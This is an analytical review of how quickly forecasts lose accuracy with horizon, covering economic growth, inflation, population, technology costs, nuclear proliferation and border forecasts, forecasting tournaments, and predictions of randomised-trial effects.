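Economic forecasters have much less data than weather forecasters, because statisticians usually publish growth figures only four times a year. The records are still long enough to show that forecasts of growth and inflation lose nearly all their skill within about a year. But forecasts of population and of the cost of some technologies remain useful after twenty years.

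### Growth and inflation

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, tested how far ahead professional forecasts are more accurate than predicting the average. They applied two statistical tests to surveys of forecasters in the euro area and seven large countries from 1996 to 2016. For economic growth from one quarter to the next, the median limit was 1.5 quarters ahead on one test and 2 on the other. For inflation over a year, it was 3 quarters on both.

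The baseline was the average over the test period itself, which no forecaster could have known in advance, so the practical limits may be a little longer. But at longer horizons the forecasters offered little more than an average. Their 2016 forecasts of American inflation, for example, settled at about 2.3%, close to the period's average of 2.27%.

The tests can also miss weak predictability. In one simulation, growth is slightly predictable at every horizon, but with 100 forecasts the tests usually put the limit at one quarter ahead. This matters little in practice, because only about 0.1% of the variation in growth four quarters ahead is predictable in that simulation.

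Zarnowitz (1967), in *Time Span of Forecasts and Predictive Accuracy*, examined five sets of American forecasts from 1947 to 1963. In the set that looked furthest ahead, the average error in the predicted change in national output roughly tripled, from $5.7 billion at three months to $16.6 billion at eighteen. Zarnowitz thought that forecasters often simply projected a steady rate of growth, which fails when growth stops. In all 20 cases where output fell, the forecasters in that set had predicted a rise. He found no significant ability in any of the five sets to predict a turning point several months ahead.

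### Why yearly growth looks predictable for longer

Isiklar and Lahiri (2006), in *How far ahead can we forecast?*, found a longer limit for annual growth. They studied monthly forecasts for 18 rich countries, starting 24 months before the end of the forecast year, and concluded that forecasts made more than about 18 months before that date have little value. So forecasters start to learn something about next year's growth around the middle of this year.

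Much of the gap between this limit and the one for quarterly growth comes from how annual growth is calculated. Annual growth compares one year's average output with the previous year's, so it partly depends on growth that has already happened. If output rises sharply in the last quarter of this year and then stays flat, next year's average will still be higher than this year's. The table is based on the assumptions that quarterly growth is completely unpredictable and that each quarter's figure is available as soon as the quarter ends.

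| Months before the end of the year | Share of the variance in annual growth already known |
|---|---|
| 18 | 2% |
| 15 | 11% |
| 12 | 32% |
| 9 | 68% |
| 6 | 89% |
| 3 | 98% |

Someone with no foresight would therefore begin to "predict" annual growth about 18 months before the year ends, and would improve fastest between 12 and 9 months before the end. Isiklar and Lahiri found that forecasts improved most between 13 and 10 months before the end.

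The same thing happens with inflation. A yearly rate that ends three quarters from now includes one quarter that is nearly over, so a forecaster can beat a forecast of the average by knowing the present. Breitung and Knüppel therefore expected a limit of at least three quarters, and the median limit was exactly three. They also cite Galbraith and Tkacz, who found that quarter-to-quarter growth was predictable for about one quarter and year-over-year growth for about four.

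The one clear exception was inflation in Japan, where the limit rose to at least six quarters when Breitung and Knüppel included periods with large changes in sales tax. The government had announced the changes well in advance, so forecasters could predict the jump in prices.

The choice of baseline matters here too. Isiklar and Lahiri mainly used a "no change" baseline, which assumes that growth will match the previous year's. Forecasters beat it in only 4 of the 18 countries at 24 months, but in 16 at 12 months. It is a harsh test at 24 months because the previous year has only just begun, so forecasters don't yet know the growth figure that the baseline uses. In most cases they beat the average of the past ten years, even at the longest horizons. Their forecasts therefore start to improve at 18 months but can still have some value at longer horizons.

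### A precise forecast and an honest range

Many long-range plans do not need a forecast for any particular year. The finances of a pension system, for example, depend mostly on average growth over decades. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested whether simple models can give reliable ranges for averages over the next 10 and 25 years. A model is well calibrated if its ranges contain the outcome as often as they should, so that a 68% range is right about 68% of the time. The 2024 version, Lunsford and West (2024), also covers 50 years and describes the procedure:

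1. Fit each model to the first 48 years of a series, for example 1871–1918.
2. Forecast the average over the following 10, 25 or 50 years, with a 68% range.
3. Check whether the actual average fell inside the range.
4. Move forward one year and repeat.

They did this for 136 series, covering ten variables, each in 7 to 18 countries. Six of the variables tend to return to an average: growth in output per person, productivity growth, inflation, money growth, population growth and stock returns. The other four tend to drift: short-term interest rates, long-term interest rates, real exchange rates and the share of output invested.

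The simplest of the six models treats every year as an independent draw around the long-run average. In the second, part of each year's departure from the average carries over to the next, and the third is a random walk. The other three, which Müller and Watson developed, use only the slow swings in the data. The most flexible of these does not require the user to specify how long shocks last. The table shows how often the 68% ranges of four models contained the outcome, taking the median across series.

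| Model | Returning variables: 10, 25, 50 years | Drifting variables: 10, 25, 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 50%, 42%, 27% | 13%, 9%, 4% |
| Partial carry-over | 70%, 66%, 54% | 55%, 40%, 31% |
| Flexible slow-swing model | 73%, 67%, 58% | 56%, 39%, 33% |
| Random walk | 95%, 98%, 100% | 70%, 72%, 78% |

The carry-over model and the flexible model were reasonably well calibrated for the returning variables at 10 and 25 years, as was the random walk for the drifting variables. At 25 years, the random walk's 68% range contained the actual outcome 72% of the time for the median series, but less than 39% of the time for a quarter of the series and more than 84% for another quarter. Lunsford and West accept the model partly because it did better when they checked the whole forecast distribution. At 50 years, they found no well-calibrated model for either group.

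The long-run average did badly because its range was too narrow. The range was calculated as if good and bad years quickly cancel out, but a country can have a poor quarter-century. For the returning variables, the carry-over model's central forecasts were no more accurate than the long-run average's. The carry-over model did better only because its 25-year range was typically about 50% wider, which raised the share of outcomes inside the range from 42% to 66%. The random walk's range for the same variables almost always contained the outcome, but it was about 14 times as wide as the narrowest range, which is too wide to be useful.

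A planner who shrinks noisy estimates needs to know how noisy they are, so a range that reflects the real uncertainty can be more useful than a slightly better central forecast. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2022), a US National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an early version of this work, compares the models' ranges with the US Social Security Administration's projections. The figures are yearly averages for 2021–45.

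| | Official projection (low to high) | Model forecast (68% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 1.6% (1.2 to 2.1) | 1.5% (0.7 to 2.3) |
| Inflation | 2.4% (1.8 to 3.0) | 2.4% (−0.4 to 5.1) |
| Productivity growth | 1.6% (1.2 to 1.9) | 1.5% (1.0 to 2.0) |
| Long-term interest rate | 4.1% (3.3 to 5.1) | 1.0% (−1.7 to 3.7) |

The two central forecasts for inflation are identical, but the models' range is more than four times as wide as the official one. The official low and high figures are scenarios with no stated probabilities, so their narrower range isn't an error, but a planner who took it for the likely range would be overconfident. Even the range for growth is wide once it compounds. After 25 years, an economy growing at 0.7% a year is 19% larger, and one growing at 2.3% is 77% larger. The interest-rate figures are the least reliable, since the models in that version worked less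 well for interest rates.

How long a shock will last is uncertain, and this affects distant forecasts most. Flynn, Meinert and Sastry (2026), in *Forecasting with Uncertain Persistence*, show that even a forecaster who reasons correctly may react too little to news at short horizons and too much at long ones. One possible reason for the overreaction at long horizons is that the most persistent possibility dominates the average, just as the lowest discount rate did in Weitzman's argument. If the share of a shock that survives each year is equally likely to be 50% or 90%, the expected share left after 20 years is 6%. If the forecaster knew that the yearly share was 70%, the average of the two, it would be less than 0.1%.

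### Population

Population growth changes much more slowly than economic growth. Lunsford and West estimate that about 81% of a departure from average population growth carries over to the next year, compared with 24% for growth in output per person. By the formula for a simple mean-reverting series, a forecast based on this year's figure has a skill of 0.66 for next year's population growth and 0.06 for next year's growth in output per person.

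The United Nations has published population projections since the 1950s, so many of them can now be checked. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a report by a US National Research Council panel, compared United Nations and World Bank projections with actual populations. For individual countries, the average error was about 5% after five years and 17% after thirty. Projections for the whole world were more accurate, because errors for different countries partly cancel and migration does not affect the total. In the late 1950s the United Nations projected a world population of 6.28 billion for 2000, and the actual population was about 6.1 billion.

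Population projections are easier to get right because most of the people they count are already alive. Apart from migrants, everyone who will be over 25 in a country 25 years from now already lives there, and death rates usually change slowly. If people born after the forecast make up 30% of the population by then, a forecaster who expects 20% too many births will overestimate the total by only 6%.

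This advantage runs out after two or three generations. By then nearly everyone alive will have been born after the forecast, and errors in predicted births will have compounded, because children who were predicted but never born have no children of their own. A forecaster who overestimates family size by 20% in every generation will overestimate the size of the third generation by 73%. A population forecast for 2050 therefore depends mostly on a count of living people, while one for 2125 depends on guesses about how many children people not yet born will want.

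### The cost of technology

Engineers have long noticed that the cost of many technologies falls by a fairly steady percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this into a forecast with a measured error. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, so that each year's cost changes by the usual percentage plus a random shock, and the shocks never wear off. The forecast is that cost will keep changing at its past average rate. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated variance of one year's shock, is

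(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the horizon in years and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The term τ comes from shocks that pile up after the forecast. The term τ²/m comes from having estimated the trend imperfectly, and it becomes the larger of the two once the horizon exceeds the length of the record.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on historical data, making 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies up to 20 years ahead, each based only on the five yearly changes before it. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Allowing part of each shock to carry over into the following year corrected this. They chose the strength of the carry-over to fit the errors, so the match in overall size is not independent evidence. But a single value fitted all 20 horizons reasonably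 well, which was not guaranteed.

Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in the price of solar panels, which fell by about 10% a year on average, with a typical yearly shock of 15%. The price in 2013 was $0.82 per watt of capacity. Their formula, including the carry-over, gives the following forecasts in 2013 dollars.

| Year | Central forecast | 68% range | Skill against "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
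| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.64 to $0.86 | 0.30 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.31 to $0.80 | 0.53 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.15 to $0.62 | 0.65 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05 to $0.42 | 0.73 |

The top of the forecast range for 2030 is about eight times the bottom, and there is still a 5% chance that panels will cost more than they did in 2013. Yet skill against a "no change" forecast rises with the horizon, because the expected fall in price grows faster than the typical error. If the model is right, skill eventually levels off at about 0.89. The objection to the simple shrinkage formula applies here, because the quantity to be predicted grows along with the noise. An investor who shrank the 2030 forecast much more heavily than the 2018 one, simply because it was further away, would discard useful information.

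The result probably makes technology forecasting look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no clear decline over the full record, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. Most of the remaining 53 were industrial chemicals. There were also signs that, more than 11 years ahead, progress was slower than forecast. Some technologies do not improve at all. Coal in the United States costs about what it did in 1890 after inflation, while the cost of nuclear electricity there has risen two- or threefold. For several decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

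### Scoring old predictions about technology

A cost curve can't show whether or when a new kind of machine will exist. Researchers measure how well people predict such things by collecting old forecasts, working out what each one claimed and judging whether it came true on time. Fye and colleagues did this in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) and found that only two of the nine features they examined, the method and the horizon, made a significant difference to accuracy. Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would.

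Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, scored 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020. They rated the overall accuracy as quite high, and found that forecasts about gathering and processing information were more accurate than those about weapons with physical effects.

These scores, like those from most of the exercises that Muehlhauser reviewed, are hard to interpret because they lack a baseline. Forecasters also chose their own topics, so an important invention that nobody mentioned does not count against them. Many old forecasts are vague, so scorers have to decide what they meant while already knowing what happened. Most of these faults affect short-range and long-range forecasts alike, so the finding that accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens is more believable than any single accuracy figure.

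### What makes decay fast or slow

| Quantity | What the records show | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, quarter to quarter | No measurable skill beyond 1–2 quarters | Average over the period |
| Inflation over a year | No measurable skill beyond about 3 quarters | Average over the period |
| Population of a country | Average error of 5% after 5 years and 17% after 30 | None |
| Price of solar panels | Typical error of a factor of 1.6 after 5 years and 3.2 after 20 (calculated) | "No change", against which skill rises |

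The quantities that stay predictable are mostly totals that build up over time, such as population or the combined effect of many small improvements in manufacturing. Growth and inflation are rates of change, and this year's rate only weakly predicts next year's. How predictable an economy looks therefore depends on the question. Nobody can say whether the United States will be in recession in eight years, but it will almost certainly still be far richer than it was in 1950.

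Feedback can also remove predictability. A central bank that wants 2% inflation will raise interest rates when it expects more and cut them when it expects less. If it does this perfectly, only surprises move inflation away from 2%, so no forecaster can beat a constant forecast of 2%. Forecast skill is then zero, even though inflation is close to 2% every year and households can plan with confidence.

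People may also react to the forecast. If traders believe a forecast that a share will rise next month, they buy it now, and the predictable rise disappears. A forecast of a recession may lead a government to prevent it. Reactions can also make a forecast come true, as when investors who expect cheap solar power build the factories that make it cheap. Demographers' forecasts affect births and deaths much less, at least over a few decades.

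All of these patterns can break when conditions change. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanovic, 2026), a study of why forecasters missed the 2021 surge in inflation, found that the source of a forecast's starting assumptions mattered more than the sophistication of the model. A long record of stable inflation is good evidence about the next year but much weaker evidence about the next forty years.

### What would settle the rate beyond 25 years

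The main obstacle is a shortage of independent tests. If a model learns from the first 48 years of a 150-year record, the remaining years have room for only two 50-year forecasts that do not overlap. Researchers would need about 27 independent tests to distinguish a forecast range that contains the outcome 68% of the time from one that contains it half the time. Seventeen countries with two tests each would provide 34 tests, but the same wars and depressions hit most of those countries at once, so the number of independent tests is much smaller.

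Parish registers and market records in parts of Europe go back several centuries and would allow more tests for population and prices, although economies before industrialisation may have behaved differently. Researchers can now check the United Nations population projections of the 1950s over almost 70 years. New evidence may be easiest to collect for technology. The records for chemicals in Farmer and Lafond's data come from a book published in 1972, so researchers could test forecasts more than 50 years ahead by collecting today's prices for the same products.

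## How fast political and world events become unpredictable

Population counts and cost records don't cover wars, revolutions or the spread of weapons, so researchers studying how predictable these are mostly rely on collections of human judgments. Few of these judgments concern events more than five years ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock says his project Expert Political Judgment did not show that experts do no better than chance beyond five years, although this is a common conclusion and people usually cite the project for it.

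### Where the five-year claim comes from

Between 1987 and 2003, Tetlock collected forecasts from specialists in politics and economics. They judged, for example, whether a party would keep its majority two elections later, or whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. The answers to each question covered every outcome and did not overlap. With three answers, a random guess is right a third of the time, so Tetlock could compare the experts with a "dart-throwing chimp" that guesses at random.

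In a 2005 book, Tetlock compared forecasts one or two years ahead with a longer-range group. Muehlhauser reports that the second group mostly looked three to five years ahead. It included only a few ten-year forecasts, and none of the 25-year forecasts had come due. The longer-range forecasts were less accurate, falling towards chance without reaching it, but the difference was smaller than Muehlhauser had first assumed. Tetlock and colleagues add that the project had no direct data on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile.

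Tetlock helped spread the pessimistic version, though. Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard often impossible* quotes a magazine article he co-wrote, which says most experts forecasting five years ahead do "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps".

The claim also confuses two baselines. As a group, the experts beat random guessing but had trouble beating a simple projection of base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), formal statistical models beat all of them. The experts' poor performance is not evidence of a predictability limit at five years, because outcomes are partly predictable if a statistical model can separate likely ones from unlikely ones.

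### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Tetlock had also asked a few people for much longer-range forecasts, though these were never a priority. In 1988, 13 forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list of 21. They also judged the likelihood of 40 possible border changes, through either secession or a transfer of territory between states. By 2022, Tetlock and colleagues could score all the forecasts.

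The questions left out countries such as Iceland, which would have made the task too easy. Most countries on the nuclear list had a weapons programme, had abandoned one or had the means to start one. Within 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) and 9 of the 40 border questions (23%) had ended in a change.

Four of the 1988 forecasters and 11 of the 1997 group counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, because they said they had worked or written on the subject. Nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders. The others were well-educated generalists. Tetlock and colleagues compared both groups with a forecast of "no change" and with a base-rate forecast, which set every candidate's probability of change to the share that had actually changed by each date. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this baseline is hard to beat. The table gives average Brier scores,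 where lower is better, and the skill they imply relative to the base-rate forecast.

| Topic and horizon | Base-rate score | Experts' score | Others' score | Experts' skill | Others' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Too few events | Too few events |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
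| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Across all three horizons, the nuclear experts averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. Expertise gave no advantage on borders, where the experts averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, which was not a significant difference.

Forecast error grew 2.5 times faster with the horizon for borders than for nuclear weapons. Changes became more common over time for both topics, which raises Brier scores even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. But the base-rate score rose by the same amount for both, about 0.08, so this does not explain why forecasts about borders lost more of their value.

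A second measure, the "area under the curve", shows the same pattern. It is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about a change that happened was higher than a randomly chosen forecast about a change that did not, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasting scores 1. In Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues' *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, the nuclear experts' figure fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, and the other forecasters' figure fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' figures fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

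Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy at every horizon, and most of all at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that disagreement about the distant date came largely from noise, which averaging removes. Many forecasters also raised their probabilities too little as the period lengthened. If the risk is constant, a 20% chance of an event within five years implies a 36% chance within ten and 67% within 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave longer-range probabilities below those implied by a constant risk, though the nuclear experts came closest to the implied values.

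### Why nuclear weapons were easier to predict than borders

One of the commentators, the political scientist Daniel Treisman, argues that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. Nuclear proliferation seems to fit. A country needs certain technology and a strong motive to build nuclear weapons, and other countries can sometimes change its mind. Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions might be enough to predict what the experts would say: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at risk, whether an alliance could reassure it, and whether sanctions, military strikes or aid could persuade it to stop.

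Over 25 years, the experts on average gave probabilities of 71% to 75% to the three countries that went on to test weapons, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The other forecasters gave them 51% to 54%. The experts also gave lower probabilities than the others to Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, which all had the means or the enemies to make a weapon plausible. They did less well on Iran, giving it 52%.

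Borders change in many more ways, and the causes differ from place to place. Someone who understands separatism in Spain may know little about a dispute between Ethiopia and Eritrea, so an expert on borders may have no special knowledge of most cases.

A planner should therefore not apply a single rate of decay to all political forecasts. On these figures, an expert's 25-year forecast about nuclear weapons deserves more trust than a 25-year forecast about borders, and perhaps more than a five-year one. Both topics also concern conditions that usually last. Countries with nuclear weapons tend to keep them, and most borders stay where they are, so a forecaster only has to identify a few exceptions.

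### How much a few events can show

The experts' advantage is less certain than the statistical tests suggest, because there were few events and some were related. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so the five nuclear changes involved only three countries. India and Pakistan also tested their weapons in the same year. Several of the border changes were related, such as those involving Serbia. For nuclear weapons, the tests compared the groups across 126 combinations of candidate, starting year and horizon, but these combinations were far from independent.

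For example, according to the reply to commentators, a government that acted whenever an expert gave a five-year probability of at least 30% would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. But only one event, Pakistan's 1998 test, fell within five years. Eleven experts had estimated its probability, so the 82% means that nine of them put it at 30% or more.

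The forecasters also had to choose from 11 probabilities (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) and were told to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. This rounding hardly affects Brier scores, but it hides the difference between a 4% risk and a 0.01% risk, which matters a great deal when the event is a catastrophe. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country, which may have made them less accurate.

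Choosing slow-moving topics probably has the opposite effect. The results therefore show that some political questions remain partly predictable for 25 years, but they don't show what share do.

The forecasters' scores also depend on the one way history turned out. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average chance of 5% to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better, but if one had, they would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better). For the next hundred years, the two groups gave almost the same average chance, 40% and 42%, so their accuracy so far does not help anyone choose between them.

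Tetlock and colleagues also extended the error curves beyond 25 years. On the extended curves, border forecasts become as bad as always saying 50% shortly after the 50-year mark, while the nuclear experts' forecasts are still better than that after a century. Always saying 50% is a very weak baseline for rare events, and even forecasting "no change" on every nuclear question easily beat it at 25 years, with a score of 0.12. The curves therefore do not show that the experts would still beat a sensible baseline after 50 years, and they rest on only three horizons.

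### Evidence from shorter forecasts

Much larger collections of forecasts exist, but they cover shorter periods. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a US intelligence research agency's forecasting tournament. Most questions were about international events between a month and a year ahead. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%, which excluded most of the very easy ones.

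Each year the project identified its most accurate 2% as "superforecasters", and about 70% of them kept that status the following year. Kokotajlo cites Tetlock's finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. On questions like these, skilled forecasters can therefore look at least 200 days further ahead than regular forecasters without being less accurate. But the comparison does not show how fast either group's skill declined, or whether the gain would be 200 days or 20 years on questions about slower-changing events. Muehlhauser notes that most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, so it provides little evidence about forecasts of ten years or more.

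The public websites Metaculus and PredictionBook have a few longer forecasts. In niplav's data, half of the forecasts on each site extended less than about four months ahead. The longest extended nearly four years on Metaculus and just over ten on PredictionBook. Because people choose what to forecast, the useful comparison is between forecasts on the same question.

There, each extra month before the answer worsened the Brier score by an average of about 0.09 on Metaculus and 0.07 on PredictionBook. If scores kept rising at that rate, forecasts would become as bad as a coin toss within about 70 to 100 days, and their average score would pass 1, the worst possible, within 14 months, which niplav points out is absurd. The steep slope probably reflects the last weeks before an answer, when news often settles the question.

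Curves that level off at the accuracy of a coin toss gave no better estimate. When niplav fitted one to each question, the typical predictability limit was 4.18 days on both sites. An exact match between two very different sites is suspicious, and 4.18 days is what the fitting program would give if it had never moved from its starting values, so the figure probably isn't evidence about forecasting. The data are good evidence that accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, but they don't show at what horizon forecasts become no better than a coin toss.

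Charles Dillon's analysis for Rethink Priorities helps explain why PredictionBook's longer-range forecasts looked better. Dillon calculated the score forecasters would have received if their probabilities had been perfectly calibrated. Their actual score was worse by 0.024 for forecasts under a year ahead and by 0.022 for those over five years ahead. Because these gaps are almost the same, nearly all the improvement came from forecasters giving more extreme probabilities to the longer-range questions, as one would expect if those questions were easier.

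Dillon also estimated how far to correct for people's tendency to expect too many events. A correction fitted to half of the data lowered a 60% forecast to about 55% if it looked less than a year ahead, and to about 41% if it looked more than five years ahead. Dillon does not recommend using these exact numbers, since the corrected long-range forecasts were still not well calibrated. But it is plausible that long-range forecasts need a larger correction. Most questions asked whether a particular event would happen, and people may be reluctant to give a low probability to something that sounds possible when it has years to occur.

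Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its own grants are closer to the decisions that planners make. Prieto's average score for them implies a skill of only 0.13 against always saying 50%, and less against a good base rate. Muehlhauser explains that such forecasts are hard to make and to learn from because staff wrote the questions quickly while filling in an internal form and rarely had clear base rates. Staff also often could not state precisely what mattered most to the decision, so some of the most important predictions may never be scored.

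### Whether short-run accuracy supports long-run views

We would have a reason to trust a distinctive view of the next century if the people who held it were also the best at forecasting the next few years. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this idea. In 2022 it asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI, over short and long periods. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

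Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a forecast of "no change" or a simple extension of the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat "no change", but it did not beat the trend. Even at horizons of about three years, careful human judgment added little to simple rules on these questions.

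The correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. One possible reason is that both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, but it did reach that level. The median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters, but the actual price was $7.50.

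In both cases the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. An overall score therefore doesn't show how well either group understands a particular technology. The AI questions are a better guide to whom to trust about AI in 2100 than an average over all 38 questions, but there are too few of them to support a firm conclusion.

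The short-run questions may also have been poorly suited to testing which side was right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most concerned about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, so early results could do little to confirm or refute their views. Four months of discussion did not bring the two sides noticeably closer. The lack of correlation means that nobody can yet use this tournament's results to favor one side's view of the next century, though it does not show that skill in short-run forecasting is useless for long-run questions. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, which will allow a comparison of three-year and eight-year forecasts.

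### Why old forecasts teach so little

Waiting would be unnecessary if researchers could learn enough from old forecasts, but Muehlhauser found it difficult to learn much of value from them, even after commissioning a new study of long-range forecasts. Besides lacking a baseline, many old predictions are too vague to check. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it did not define "reliable". Even precise predictions can be hard to check. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that the researchers found disagreed substantially, and one counted only those aged 15 and over.

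Few of the forecasters stated probabilities, so we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time was well calibrated at 50% confidence or overconfident at 90%. Many also had little reason to be accurate, since nobody had a definite plan to check the results. The studies did not assign forecasters to different methods at random, so they can't show which methods caused better forecasts. The average accuracy of these forecasts is therefore very weak evidence of how far ahead politics is predictable.

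### What would settle the rate

A better study would collect probabilities from many people on the same questions at several horizons, and fix the baselines in advance using only past data. It would also collect repeated forecasts for the same date, so that only the distance to that date changes. For example, people could estimate in 2030, 2040 and 2045 the probability that a country will have nuclear weapons in 2050. The 25-year study used questions about whether an event would happen within 5, 10 or 25 years, so the event became more likely as the horizon grew.

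The choice of questions would still affect the result. Tetlock and colleagues propose that believers in long-range forecasting and skeptics design the study together, each side nominating fair but difficult questions for the other. Both would state beforehand what they expect and how far each result would change their minds. To avoid another large group of zeros, forecasters could give the dates by which an event is 25%, 50% or 75% likely to have happened.

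The study would also have to be much larger. Suppose the events have a base rate of 10%, and forecasters can split the questions into two equal groups, one where each event has a 19.5% chance of happening and one where each has a 0.5% chance. That would give them a true skill of 0.1, and researchers would need about 280 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 25-year study had 42 questions on one topic and 40 on the other, and many of them were related.

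Some evidence may be available sooner. Muehlhauser reports that all the forecasts in Expert Political Judgment, except those on nuclear war that run to 2047 and 2097, were due to have answers by 2026, so researchers could now score any other long-range ones that remain. A new 25-year tournament would take until the 2050s, but its five-year and ten-year results would show whether skill falls faster on some topics than on others. If forecasters lost nearly all their skill within ten years even on questions nominated by the optimists, the sceptics' case would be much stronger.

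## How well the long-run effects of an action can be foreseen

A government that expects a rival to test a nuclear weapon within ten years still needs to know how much sanctions or a new alliance would change the odds before it can decide what to do. Tetlock and colleagues scored state forecasts, which predict whether events such as nuclear tests and border changes will happen. A strategist choosing between actions needs causal forecasts, which predict how much each action would change what happens. Accuracy in state forecasts is a poor guide to accuracy in causal ones, and vice versa.

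Anything that would change the outcome equally with and without the action drops out of a causal forecast. Suppose forecasts of a farming family's income ten years from now typically miss by $1,000, with or without a gift of livestock. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in forecasting the effect of the gift is

$1,000 × √[2(1 − ρ)]

When drought and crop prices cause nearly all the uncertainty, ρ might be 0.99, and the error in the predicted effect is only $141. If ρ is 0.5, the error is $1,000, and if ρ is lower still, the effect is harder to predict than the income. Predicting an effect can also require more accuracy than predicting an outcome. An error of 1% is excellent for a twenty-year population forecast, but far too large for predicting the effect of a child benefit that might raise the population by 0.2%.

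Nobody can observe the same family both with and without the livestock. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the livestock at random, so the average difference between families that received it and families that didn't is a fair estimate of its effect. Trials are therefore the best available test of causal forecasts.

### Forecasting the results of trials

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of research results on 100 projects, 66 of which had reported their findings. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well. Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters. But when Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy,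 the economists were far more accurate than the households.

Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, found in five studies that 640 behavioural scientists predicted behaviour no better than simple rules such as "interventions have no effect", and often did worse.

These findings are compatible, because forecasts can rank effects correctly and still be much too large. Suppose two programmes have true effects of 0 and 0.1, and an expert predicts 0.2 and 0.4. The expert has picked the better programme, but the forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.065, against 0.005 for always predicting zero. Dividing both forecasts by four would cut their error to about 0.001. Experts who overestimate may therefore be useful despite poor raw scores, if someone knows how far to shrink their forecasts.

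A planner with two options may only need to know which is better. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics about seven large experiments. Only 65% of individual experts identified the better of two policies, when guessing would have been right half the time.

AI systems now forecast treatment effects in economics well. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the published plans of studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked for the size of each effect. The test used only results first made public after each model's knowledge cutoff. On 862 effects from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021 in units of the outcome's variance, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero (a skill of 0.47) and 0.035 for predicting the average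 effect in the other papers (a skill of 0.39).

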